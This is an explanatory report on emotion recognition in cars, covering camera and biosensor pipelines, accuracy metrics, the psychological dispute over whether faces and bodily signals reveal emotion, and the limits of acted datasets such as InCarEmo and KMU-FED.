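# Emotion recognition in vehicles: reliability, bias across populations, and privacy

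## How a car infers a driver's emotion

Emotion recognition systems in vehicles infer what a driver or passenger feels from an image of the face, a recording of the voice or a bodily signal such as heart rate. A program trained on labelled examples converts this input into an output such as "angry" or "stressed". The technique is part of affective computing, a field that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard pioneered in the late twentieth century. Researchers have studied its use in cars for more than twenty years, at first mainly for safety and more recently for comfort as well. Much of the hardware is the same as in driver monitoring systems, which usually check the driver for drowsiness and distraction.

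### Drowsiness, distraction and emotion

*Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) divides the driver's state into drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions and intoxication. It links each of these to indicators, and each indicator to the sensors that can measure it. For example, a camera can measure blink rate, which is an indicator of drowsiness. The scheme helps explain why people conflate these monitoring tasks, because a single camera pointed at the face can be used to monitor drowsiness, distraction and emotion.

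The tasks differ in how much the software must infer beyond what it measures. A driver whose eyelids stay shut cannot see the road, whatever the cause. Regulators define distraction almost as concretely. The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* describes equipment that recognises the driver's "level of visual attention to the traffic situation". UN Regulation No. 183, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted in March 2026, covers prolonged distraction of the driver's visual focus, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). Neither definition requires a judgement about how the driver feels.

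Emotion can't be tied to a physical sign in this way, and psychologists dispute whether a face reveals it at all. *LLMs in the Loop* (Chandrayan and Alvarez, 2026), a survey of driver monitoring with language models, found that definitions were inconsistent for all three tasks and varied most for emotion. Some studies look for anger or fear, others for stress or boredom, and others for a position on a continuous scale. Researchers then compare the results as if they measured the same thing. A camera's good score for detecting drowsiness is not evidence that it can detect anger.

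### What the systems are for

The safety argument rests on the effect of mood on driving. Braun, Weber and Alt (2021), two of whom worked at BMW, reviewed the experiments in *Affective Automotive User Interfaces*. They report a common view among traffic researchers that people drive best at medium arousal (how activated a person is) and mildly positive valence (how pleasant a feeling is). The evidence is strongest for anger, which most simulator studies link to worse driving. However, one analysis of everyday driving data found that angry drivers drove more aggressively but handled the car about as well as drivers in a neutral state.

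Correctly detecting a driver's emotion does not settle how the car should respond, and the results that Braun and colleagues collected are mixed. In a simulator study of 17 drivers, happy music made driving worse and sad music made it calmer. Angry drivers who chose their own music drove more aggressively than angry drivers without music, but they also reacted faster. Blue cabin light reduced self-reported anger among 30 people. In another experiment, with 60 drivers, ambient light worsened lane keeping, an empathic voice assistant eased both anger and sadness, and an emoji that mirrored the driver's mood could make a bad mood worse. On real roads, advance warnings of congestion reduced aggressive driving among people prone to anger but increased it among others.

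Emotion recognition also has a use in automated driving. At Level 3 of the six-level automation scale from SAE International, an engineering society, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. Halin and colleagues argue that the monitoring system must then judge whether the driver is fit to take control, now or in the near future. Emotion would be one part of that judgement.

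Karas, Schuller and Schuller (2024), in *Audiovisual Affect Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, expect attention to move from drivers to passengers as automation advances. They describe cars that adjust their driving style, lighting, route or assistant's voice to the occupants' mood. Errors in these adjustments, such as merely annoying lighting, are less serious than errors during a handover, when a wrong judgement of fitness could put an unready person in charge of a moving car.

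### Categories and scales

Some systems output a probability for each emotion category on a fixed list, often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, and report the most likely one. The others output scores for valence and arousal, for example −0.6 for valence and 0.8 for arousal on scales from −1 to 1.

Categories are easy to act on, since a designer can write a rule for "angry", but they force a mixed or faint feeling into one category. Scores can express degrees, and they suit the goal of guiding a driver towards medium arousal. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they score similarly on both scales, and a designer might want the car to respond to them differently. Many driving studies use a simpler method than either and only classify whether the driver is stressed.

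### From the face to a label

A face system typically begins with a near-infrared lamp and a camera sensitive to the same light. The driver cannot see the light, so the system can work at night without dazzling anyone. A face detector finds the face in each frame and crops the picture to it.

The software then describes the expression. It can place landmarks, which are points on the brows, eyelids, nose and lips, and record their relative positions. It can also estimate action units, the numbered muscle movements in a coding system that the psychologist Paul Ekman helped devise. Raised cheeks (unit 6) and lifted lip corners (unit 12) together make a smile. Many systems instead feed the cropped image to a convolutional neural network, which learns its own visual features from labelled pictures.

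A classifier turns the description into a probability for each emotion. These probabilities fluctuate from frame to frame. For example, a driver who says "oh" may look surprised for a fraction of a second. Software therefore smooths the output, for example by averaging it over a few seconds, or classifies whole stretches of video at once. Heavier smoothing removes more false detections, but also more real expressions that are brief.

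*Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (2026) describes how Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues detected stress in infrared videos from an existing simulator dataset. They fitted a three-dimensional face model to every frame, which separates expression from the shape of the person's face. Each frame became 56 numbers, 50 for expression and six for the pose of the head and jaw. They also recorded how much each number had changed since the previous frame, and cut the sequence into nine-second windows. A transformer, a neural network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another, then labelled each window "stress" or "no stress". In their statistical tests, the average expression differed only weakly between stressful and ordinary driving, but the speed of facial movement differed a lot, which a system that judged single still images would miss.

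Their model also used a comparison with the same person's facial movements on an undisturbed drive. A car using this method would need a stored record of how each driver's face moves on an ordinary trip.

Chandrayan and Alvarez note that glasses, hair, reflections and a turned head can spoil a near-infrared image. Ordinary colour cameras have most of the same problems and also work poorly in low light.

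### From pulse and skin to a label

*A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* (Maleki Varnosfaderani, Shaikh and Forouzanfar, 2025) sorts in-car body sensors by their contact with the driver. Electrodes on the steering wheel touch the skin and pick up the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A wristband, which also touches the skin, can measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting what comes back, a method called photoplethysmography. It can also carry electrodes that measure electrodermal activity, changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. Sensors in the seat can pick up the ECG through clothing. Radar detects the small chest movements caused by heartbeat and breathing, and a camera can recover the pulse from slight changes in the light the face reflects.

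Drivers would presumably prefer sensors that need no contact, but noise affects these more. In one test in the review, a radar unit in a seat back measured heart rate with an error as low as 1.82% when the car stood still, and 13% when it moved. The test had three participants, all in the passenger seat. The problem with contact sensors is that drivers let go of them. Steering-wheel electrodes that need both hands gave reliable recordings for about 46% of driving time in a trial with 19 people. A near-infrared camera matched a finger sensor with 95% accuracy among 20 drivers, but its developers reported results from actual driving for only five. Several other designs in the review had one or two test subjects, so these figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what a buyer could expect.

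A band-pass filter first limits the raw signal to the frequencies at which a heart can plausibly beat. Vibration can fall within the same band, so an adaptive filter may use a motion sensor to estimate which part of the signal follows the motion, and subtract it.

Next comes the calculation of features. Heart rate is the simplest. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, often serves as a sign of stress, with low variability usually read as high stress. A common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For N successive intervals RR between beats:

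RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

If four successive intervals between heartbeats are 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds, the differences are 10, −20 and 15, and RMSSD is about 16 milliseconds. If a bump in the road then makes the software place the middle beat 60 milliseconds too late, the intervals become 800, 870, 730 and 805. The average heart rate is still 75 beats a minute, but RMSSD rises to about 100 milliseconds. A sensor that measures heart rate well enough can therefore be unfit for measuring heart-rate variability, and validating it only for heart rate leaves the stress measure untested.

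Skin conductance has a slow level that drifts over minutes, and short peaks that follow a startling or exciting event by a few seconds. Software separates the two, then counts the peaks or measures their height. The peaks track arousal but carry little information about valence, so a fright and a pleasant surprise can look much the same. Hydration, skin properties and electrode placement also affect the reading, according to Chandrayan and Alvarez. The features for each stretch of time go to a classifier. In older systems this was often a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes of examples.

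### Combining face and body

Engineers can combine the facial and bodily streams before or after classification. In early fusion, they put the numbers from both streams into one list and train a single classifier on it. In late fusion, each stream has its own classifier, and a rule combines the two outputs, for example by averaging the probabilities. Late fusion can keep working when one sensor loses its signal, for example because the driver has taken a hand off the wheel.

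Timing complicates early fusion because the heart and sweat glands respond more slowly than the facial muscles. A list that pairs the face and pulse at the same instant may therefore combine the face's reaction to one event with the pulse's reaction to an earlier one. Valergaki and colleagues tried to address this with cross-attention, which lets the network learn which moments in one stream are relevant to which moments in the other. They combined the face with heart rate, breathing rate and perspiration around the nose.

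### What counts as the right answer

Researchers train and score all of these systems by comparing the output with a label, called the ground truth, which they can get in three ways.

Researchers can label the emotion in a recording of a driver in three ways. They can ask the driver, which is the most direct way to learn what someone feels. But a driver cannot fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a junction, and an answer after the trip depends on memory and on what the driver is willing to admit. They can ask observers to judge the recording, which does not interrupt the driver but is slow and expensive, and measures what the driver appears to feel. Or they can take the label from the situation, marking a recording "angry" because an actor was told to look angry, or "frustrated" because an experimenter staged a traffic jam. This is cheap and gives clear labels, but it assumes that everyone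 responded as planned.

Valergaki and colleagues labelled stress according to the driving situation. In a simulated drive, they counted a window as "stress" if more than 40% of its frames fell in a phase when participants had to text. Texting at the wheel may well be stressful, but it also makes people look down, and head pose was among the facial measures most strongly correlated with the stress label. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise distraction from texting, since the label does not distinguish it from stress.

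### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a system classifies 100 short clips of drivers, of which 80 are truly neutral and 20 truly angry. A table of true labels against outputs, called a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Output: neutral | Output: angry |
|---|---|---|
| Truly neutral (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Truly angry (20) | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the system labels correctly, here (76 + 8) / 100, or 84%. This is only four percentage points higher than the score of a program that labels every clip "neutral". Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labeled correctly in each class. The system labels 95% of neutral clips and 40% of angry clips correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%, compared with 50% for the program that labels every clip "neutral".

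F1 measures performance on the class of interest, here "angry". It combines precision, the share of "angry" outputs that are correct (8 of 12, or 67%), with recall, the share of angry clips that the system finds (8 of 20, or 40%). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.50 in this example.

None of these figures applies directly to a car, because drivers are probably angry in far fewer than one clip in five. Suppose they were angry in one clip in a hundred. Out of 1,000 clips, the same system would detect four of the ten angry ones and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 neutral ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

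A further measure, AUROC, is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With these definitions the results of Valergaki and colleagues are easy to read:

| Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Bodily signals alone | 51.0% | 49.8% | 0.44 | 0.53 |
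| Both, early fusion | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Both, cross-attention | 86.6% | 87% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The paper's abstract compares the best result with that of bodily signals alone, which makes the gain from fusion look very large. The best fused system was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the face alone, and its accuracy varied by about five points between rounds of testing. Early fusion did slightly worse than the face alone. Average heart rate and breathing rate differed very clearly between the texting phases and normal driving, with p-values below one in ten million, but the classifier that used only bodily signals did no better than chance. These results are compatible because a signal can shift reliably across a group but reveal almost nothing about one person in a single nine-second window.

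The choice of test subjects matters as much as the metric. If clips of the same driver appear in both training and test data, a model can score higher by using what it learned about that person's face or resting pulse. A subject-independent test uses only people who were not in the training data, which matches the situation of a new car with a new owner. In *VEmotion*, Bethge and colleagues (2021) compared their system, which predicts emotion from the driving context, with one that reads facial expressions. Their system's advantage was 29% when the training data included the test subject and 8.5% when it did not. Valergaki and colleagues kept test subjects out of training, but their model still had each subject's undisturbed drive for comparison.

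### What researchers have studied

Zepf, Hernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Driver Emotion Recognition for Intelligent Vehicles*, searched the literature back to 2002 and found 63 peer-reviewed articles on recognising emotion in drivers. Most concerned states with high arousal and negative valence, such as anger and stress. The studies favoured cardiac activity, electrodermal activity and speech as signals, and usually used supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This is a small literature for two decades, and it offers much less on sadness or contentment, or on telling one pleasant state from another. A car would need to make those distinctions to match music and lighting to a driver's mood.

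Cameras have since replaced bodily signals as the preferred source of data. Chandrayan and Alvarez found that colour and near-infrared cameras are now the main sensors for detecting both distraction and emotion, largely because they do not bother the driver. Karas and colleagues add that carmakers already install cameras and microphones for speech and gesture commands, so emotion recognition may need no new hardware.

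The software is changing too. Some of the 45 studies that Chandrayan and Alvarez reviewed replace the chain of separate steps with a vision-language model, a network trained jointly on images and text that can describe images in words. One such system uses a single model to detect distraction, drowsiness and emotion. Researchers mostly test these systems on standard datasets and seldom report response times, although cars have limited computing power on board. Accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. One vision-language system in the survey reached 100% on a set of driver-facing recordings and 74% on FER2013, a general collection of facial expressions.

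## Whether faces and bodily signals reveal emotion

A system that labels a driver "angry" depends on a link between what the driver feels and what the sensor measures. Psychologists agree that some link exists but disagree about how strong it is, why it often fails, and whether anyone can infer a particular feeling from a scowl or a racing heart.

### Theories of emotional expression

Paul Ekman's basic-emotion theory holds that humans share a small set of emotions, each with its own facial expression. The classic six are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised many of these posed expressions, and psychologists widely took this as evidence that the expressions are universal (*Cultural differences in the production of emotional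 facial expressions*, 2026).

In basic-emotion theory, the typical angry face has lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, but people vary it or hide it. Proponents attribute most of this variation to influences outside the emotion itself, such as social rules about what to show. On this view, a furious driver who smiles at a passenger is masking an angry expression, and a good enough camera might still detect traces of it.

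In Klaus Scherer's component process model, an appraisal theory, facial expressions result from a rapid series of judgements. A person judges whether an event is new, then whether it is pleasant, then what it means for their goals, and finally whether they can control it. Each judgement moves particular facial muscles. Fear combines high novelty with low control, so a frightened person might raise their eyebrows first and drop their jaw shortly afterwards.

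Zhang, Ihme and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Multidimensional and Dynamic Nature of Facial Expressions*, tested this sequence in a driving simulator. They analysed 37 people whose automated car was hit by a vehicle swerving out of the opposite lane. Over the next five seconds, software tracked movements of the brows and eyelids, which the study treated as signs of novelty, and of the mouth and jaw, which it treated as signs of low control. Both sets of movements were more active than on a relaxing drive, and the brows and eyelids reacted first.

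The order fits Scherer's model, but the startle from a loud crash could produce some of the same early movements. The drivers' own ratings of how much control they felt did not differ significantly between the two drives, although their faces showed the supposed signs of losing control. The experiment also compared fear only with relaxation, so it can't show whether the sequence distinguishes fear from other emotions, such as anger at the other driver.

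Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist theory departs further from Ekman's. It treats "anger" as a category that people use to group very different episodes. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), which Barrett co-wrote, gives the examples of being cut off in traffic and discovering a partner's infidelity. Different episodes call for different actions, so the theory predicts that the face and body will respond differently too. On this view, variation is part of the emotion, and there may be no underlying standard expression for a camera to detect.

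The best design for the system depends on which theory is right. If Ekman is right, one model trained on many faces could work for most drivers. If Scherer is right, software that tracks the order and timing of movements should work better. If Barrett is right, the software also needs information about the person and the situation, and a larger collection of labelled faces will not replace that information.

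### The 2019 review

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) made the most thorough challenge to reading emotions from faces. They reviewed the research on the six classic emotions and counted their own earlier experiments with posed photographs among the work that had encouraged a simplistic view.

Barrett and colleagues assessed reliability, meaning how often people make the predicted expression when they feel the emotion, and specificity, meaning how rarely they make it when they don't. For both, they treated rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They also asked whether the results generalise across studies, situations and populations. A fourth criterion, validity, requires independent evidence that the person was in the supposed state, and researchers have almost never tested it.

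By this scale, the evidence for reliability was weak. The review drew on a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of an emotion and that of its predicted expression averaged 0.31. An earlier, smaller version of the analysis had found that people made the predicted expression more often than chance for every emotion except fear.

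Barrett reports that about 35% of people in urban cultures made at least some of the movements of a scowl when angry, in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a magazine article reposted on Pocket. A system that looked only for scowls would therefore miss about two in three angry episodes, even if it measured every facial movement perfectly.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later version of the meta-analysis that separates complete expressions from partial ones. The average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 with partial ones included. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Software trained on complete, textbook expressions would rarely have one to detect.

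A system also needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry. Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for this, because most studies do not report it. Yet it largely determines what a scowl is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a scowling driver is angry is:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

Suppose that drivers are angry 5% of the time and scowl in 35% of those moments. If they also scowl 10% of the time when they are not angry, a scowling driver has a 16% chance of being angry. If they scowl only 1% of the time when not angry, the chance is 65%. Only the 35% comes from research. The missing figure, how often drivers scowl when they are not angry, changes the answer fourfold. Doubling the 35% to 70%, with the 10% unchanged, would raise the chance only from 16% to 27%.

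There is good evidence that facial expressions have causes other than emotion. Psychologists long regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners, as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies described in the review, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning judo fighters smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

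Barrett and colleagues argue that the same facial movement can mean different things in different situations, and that current technology detects facial movements rather than emotions.

### Replies to the review

Critics accept much of the data but interpret it differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied to Durán and Fernández-Dols that the association was about 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. They added that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out relevant studies, including those that compare the same person at different moments, and that adding these studies would make the association stronger.

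The comparison with other effects counters the claim that no meaningful link exists, but it does not show that the link is strong enough for use in a car. A correlation of 0.30 means that the intensity of the emotion accounts for only 9% of the variation in the expression. Psychologists can learn a lot from an effect of that size when they study thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for judging one driver's emotion.

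The complaint about missing studies matters more for vehicles, since a car can observe the same driver for years. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) measured feelings and expressions in competitive tennis matches. Within the same player, the correlation between felt and shown emotion was 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. For won points, each extra unit of felt intensity roughly doubled the odds of a visible positive expression, whether the players or outside coders judged it. These links are much stronger than the averages in the meta-analyses. But a tennis player reacts to a clear success or failure in front of an opponent, which may encourage expression more than a commute does.

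*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) also supports a richer link between faces and emotion. The study examined 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos for any patterns in the data, without limiting the search to six textbook expressions. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, with considerable similarity between cultures. *More than just smiling* (2026) likewise suggests that some positive emotions have discernible facial patterns in natural settings. Older results may therefore be weak partly because researchers looked for the wrong expressions. However, the video study also found "massive" individual differences in experience, and a pattern across thousands of reactions can still be unreliable for one person at one moment.

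### Heart rate and skin conductance

Bodily signals raise the same problem as the face, even though few people can control their sweating. Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and sweating. Emotions did change the body, with average effects increasing for 59.4% of the measures across the emotion categories, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

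Responses also varied widely within each emotion. The method used to provoke the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of this variation. Individual studies have often found a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, but according to Barrett and colleagues, the patterns differ between studies, even when they use the same methods and kind of participants. During anger, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

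This debate predates the one about driver monitoring and remains open. In *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013), Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues disputed an earlier meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench that claimed support for distinct emotions. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) presents the argument that if emotions evolved to deal with recurring threats and opportunities, each should prepare the body in its own way. Some defenders of distinct patterns also argue that laboratory films and pictures are too weak to produce the full response. Barrett is a senior author of the 2018 meta-analysis and an author of the theory it favours, which is a reason to look for independent replication.

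Researchers agree more that bodily signals carry some information about valence, meaning whether an emotion is positive or negative. *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* describes earlier reviews in which responses followed valence more consistently than particular emotions and were stronger for negative emotions. Positive emotions seem especially hard to separate. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites a meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues in which positive emotions produced weak and highly variable responses or none, and could not be told apart.

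Skin conductance tracks arousal much better than valence because the sweat glands respond to the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Fear activates this branch, but so do physical effort and pleasant excitement. Skin conductance could rise by the same amount in a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist, one who struggles with a tight parking space and one who hears on the radio that their team has just scored.

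A better electrode can't solve this, because the reading doesn't contain information about the cause. Heart rate adds some information, since the parasympathetic nervous system also influences it and dominates at rest. But heart rate also responds to the physical demands of what a person is doing or about to do.

Oh, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *DRER*, summarise a simulator study by Ooi and colleagues in which a classifier used skin conductance alone. It distinguished neutral driving from stress, and neutral driving from anger, with 85% accuracy. As expected, accuracy was lower for distinguishing stress from anger, at about 70%, where guessing would give 50% if the two were equally common. The signal still carried some information about which emotion was present, but different simulated scenarios provoked stress and anger, so the classifier may have used differences between the scenarios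 as well as between the emotions.

### The limits of ground truth

All of these results depend on knowing what the person felt, which no method can establish with certainty. Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, in the body or the brain, that identifies an emotion consistently across studies. Researchers can't use a bodily signal as the final check, because they can only learn what it means by comparing it with a report or judgement they already trust. A system's reported accuracy is therefore its agreement with somebody's judgement.

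Even a willing driver can give a poor self-report, because people must notice a feeling and put it into words. Some people have alexithymia, or difficulty describing their emotions. The questionnaire's wording also limits the answer. For example, a driver offered only "angry" or "neutral" cannot report being worried about arriving late.

Many experiments ask observers to choose from a short list of emotions, which inflates agreement. When researchers offered other explanations, observers readily described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled", and a driver looking for an exit could be either. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams in which her face, seen on its own, is easy to misread. The full picture shows her triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

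If such observers label the training data, a system learns to predict what people would say a face shows. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse how people label a face with how accurately they judge what the person feels. A model that reproduced the observers' labels perfectly would also repeat all their mistakes.

Labelling a facial expression by the situation that produced it can mislead, even when the intended emotion seems obvious. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Joseph Campos, one of the researchers, later concluded with his team that these movements showed distress more generally.

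Zhang and colleagues checked their "fear" label against self-reports. After the simulated crash, participants rated "scared" at an average of 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.00 after the relaxing drive. They gave higher ratings to "surprised" (2.94), "alert" (3.77) and "attentive" (3.83), so recordings labelled "fear" would mostly show people who were more alert than afraid. Combining several kinds of label can expose such disagreements, but researchers must still decide which label to trust.

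### Faces at the wheel

The judo results suggest that strong feelings may leave little trace on the face when a person drives alone, with no companion to express them to, although lone drivers also react to other road users and talk on the phone. Facial expressions do not always match feelings in company either. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), speakers on video calls reported much more anger in the condition designed to provoke it, but measured facial anger did not differ significantly between conditions, and measured joy was about as high in the anger condition as in the joy condition. An annoyed driver who chats politely with a passenger could show a similar mismatch.

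Driving also produces expressions unrelated to emotion. Oh and colleagues give the example of a driver frowning at sunlight, which a system might misread as a sign of an unpleasant state. Squinting into a low sun can involve lowered brows and tightened eyelids, both of which are part of the predicted expression of anger. People also scowl when they concentrate, as they may at a busy junction. These errors would cluster at dawn and dusk or on difficult roads, so averaging over a longer period would not remove them.

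### The case for the technology

A defender can accept all of this and still argue that the technology is useful, because suggesting quieter music doesn't require certainty. In the example above, a scowl raised the probability of anger from 5% to 16%. That might justify a harmless response or a search for more evidence, but it would not justify taking control from the driver.

Context can provide some of that evidence. Suppose the car detects that another vehicle has just cut in, and that 40% of drivers are angry at such moments. With the same scowling rates as before, a scowl raises the probability of anger to 70%. This assumes that drivers who aren't angry scowl no more often than usual after a near miss. If they scowl 25% of the time because they are concentrating, the probability is 48%, only slightly above the original 40%. Designers would therefore need to measure how often angry and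 non-angry drivers scowl in the same situation. They would also need to check how much the camera adds to the context, since the VEmotion system described earlier used only driving context and still outperformed a face-reading system.

Combining signals can also compensate for the weaknesses of each. In principle, facial expressions can help identify valence and skin conductance can help identify arousal. Oh and colleagues combined the two to distinguish eight states in 13 simulator drivers. Accuracy was about 40% with the face alone, about 35% with skin conductance alone and 86.8% with the final combined system. The size of this gain should be treated with caution because they describe dividing the recordings into training and test sets but do not describe keeping whole drivers out of training. The model may therefore have learned how these 13 people respond. Agreement between signals is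 also weaker evidence of an emotion when one event could have affected both. For example, a sudden noise can lift the eyebrows and make the palms sweat without making anyone angry.

Barrett and colleagues object to reading feelings from facial movements without context. They think that many measurements, taken from the same person in many situations, could identify emotions far better than a face alone. A car is in some ways a good place to try this, because it often carries the same driver and already records speed, steering and traffic, but it would require a long and detailed record of that person's behaviour.

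People are much worse at telling whether an expression is genuine than at naming it, according to *Expression Authenticity*. A passenger can also mistake concentration for annoyance, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from software. But the passenger has usually seen the same road, often knows the driver, and can ask what is wrong. A fair comparison would test the software against such a passenger on ordinary drives, not against a stranger who sees only a cropped picture of the face.

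## Tests on acted and scripted recordings

Accuracies above 95% in papers on driver emotion mostly come from small sets of recordings in which people show one clear expression at a time. Researchers use acted recordings because they can't safely frighten or enrage someone in traffic, and a week of ordinary driving might contain no disgust. Actors can provide as many examples of each emotion as researchers want.

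### Acted dialogues in parked cars

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese carmaker Seres, recorded 25 people in parked cars for *InCarEmo*. The team chose topics such as traffic and trip planning, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 dialogues on them. A language model labelled the emotions in each dialogue, and trained annotators reviewed the scripts and labels.

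The participants took performance training and acted the dialogues in pairs, one as the driver and the other as a passenger or the car's voice assistant. A dashcam under the rear-view mirror filmed their faces and a separate microphone recorded their voices. This produced 3,600 clips of one utterance each, lasting 7.5 seconds on average. Each clip is labelled neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised or anxious.

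Experts then checked every clip, and participants re-recorded any in which the speech was unclear, something covered the face or the expression did not fit the intended label. Three experts labelled each clip independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The re-recording partly explains that high agreement. A real driver may say something angry with a calm face, but a participant who did so had to record the clip again. In the research on felt emotions described earlier, people made the predicted expression in only 22% of emotional episodes on average. Nearly every InCarEmo clip contains the intended expression because the experts rejected those that didn't.

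A good score on InCarEmo therefore shows that a model can tell intended expressions apart, but not that it can detect felt emotions, because a participant who performs an angry line well counts as angry even if they are bored or enjoying themselves. Suppose a camera recognises 70% of acted angry faces, and drivers make some part of a scowl in 35% of their angry moments, the share that Barrett reports for urban cultures. Even if real scowls were as clear as acted ones, the camera would detect only about a quarter of the drivers' angry moments.

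### Results on InCarEmo

Yang and colleagues built their own model, CAMEL-emotion, from separate networks for video, audio and text. They trained each network on InCarEmo, then trained the three together so that the face, voice and words from the same clip produced similar internal representations. The model identified the emotion by a vote among several small classifiers. They also made an English version of InCarEmo by translating the dialogues and synthesising English speech from the Chinese recordings.

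| Input to CAMEL-emotion | Accuracy, Chinese original | Accuracy, English version |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 70.99% | 72.52% |
| Audio | 73.80% | 48.09% |
| Text | 41.69% | 51.91% |
| Video and audio | 81.13% | 69.47% |
| Video and text | 71.83% | 74.81% |
| Audio and text | 80.00% | 58.78% |
| All three | 82.25% | 77.86% |

The best result, 82.25%, depends mainly on the face and voice. Adding text gained 1.12 percentage points, or about four clips in a test set of roughly 360. In the English version, adding the synthetic voice to the video model lowered accuracy from 72.52% to 69.47%. Fusion can therefore reduce accuracy when one of the signals is poor.

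Training on InCarEmo greatly improved the models' results. When Yang and colleagues left the speech network as its developers had released it and trained only a small classifier on top, it scored 16.34%, about what guessing would give with six equally common emotions. When they trained the network itself, it scored 73.80%. Emotion-LLaMA, a language model that other researchers had already adapted to emotion, rose from 46.48% to 74.65% after training on the dataset. These models learned from people who had taken the same performance training as the test subjects, so the results don't measure how well they would do with people who had not.

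GPT-4o, which had no training on the dataset, labelled 57.56% of clips correctly from video alone and 75.58% when it also received the text. The gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and a language model first labelled them, so the test partly measured whether GPT-4o could recognise the emotion in its own writing. The video-only figure is more relevant to a driver who sits alone and says nothing, and it was low even though experts had checked the clips for clear expressions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

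### Two or three test subjects

Yang and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The test was subject-independent, meaning that no test subject appeared in the training data, but 10% of 25 people is only two or three people.

The 360 test clips come from only three people, so the result is less precise than the number of clips suggests. If each clip came from a different person, the margin of error would be about four points either way. With three people, one unusual face or voice can shift the average much further. If one of them scored 60% instead of 90%, the overall accuracy would fall by ten points. Yang and colleagues give one figure per model, with no range across different groups of test subjects. They could obtain a range by repeating the training 25 times and testing on a different person each time.

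### Near-perfect scores on KMU-FED

The vision-language system mentioned earlier reached 100% on KMU-FED, a set of driver faces from Keimyung University in South Korea. Jeong and Ko introduced KMU-FED in *Driver's Facial Expression Recognition in Real-Time for Safe Driving* (2018) because they knew of no existing set of facial expressions from a driving environment. They mounted a near-infrared camera on the dashboard or steering wheel of a real car and collected 55 image sequences from 12 people. The light comes from various directions, and hair or sunglasses partly cover some faces.

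The sequences contain 1,106 images of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Jeong and Ko do not explain how they got drivers to show disgust or fear, but the drivers probably posed. *Vision-Based Road Rage Detection Framework in Automotive Safety Applications* notes that every face points towards the camera and none is neutral. A model trained only on KMU-FED must therefore assign an emotion to every face, although a driver's face is presumably neutral most of the time.

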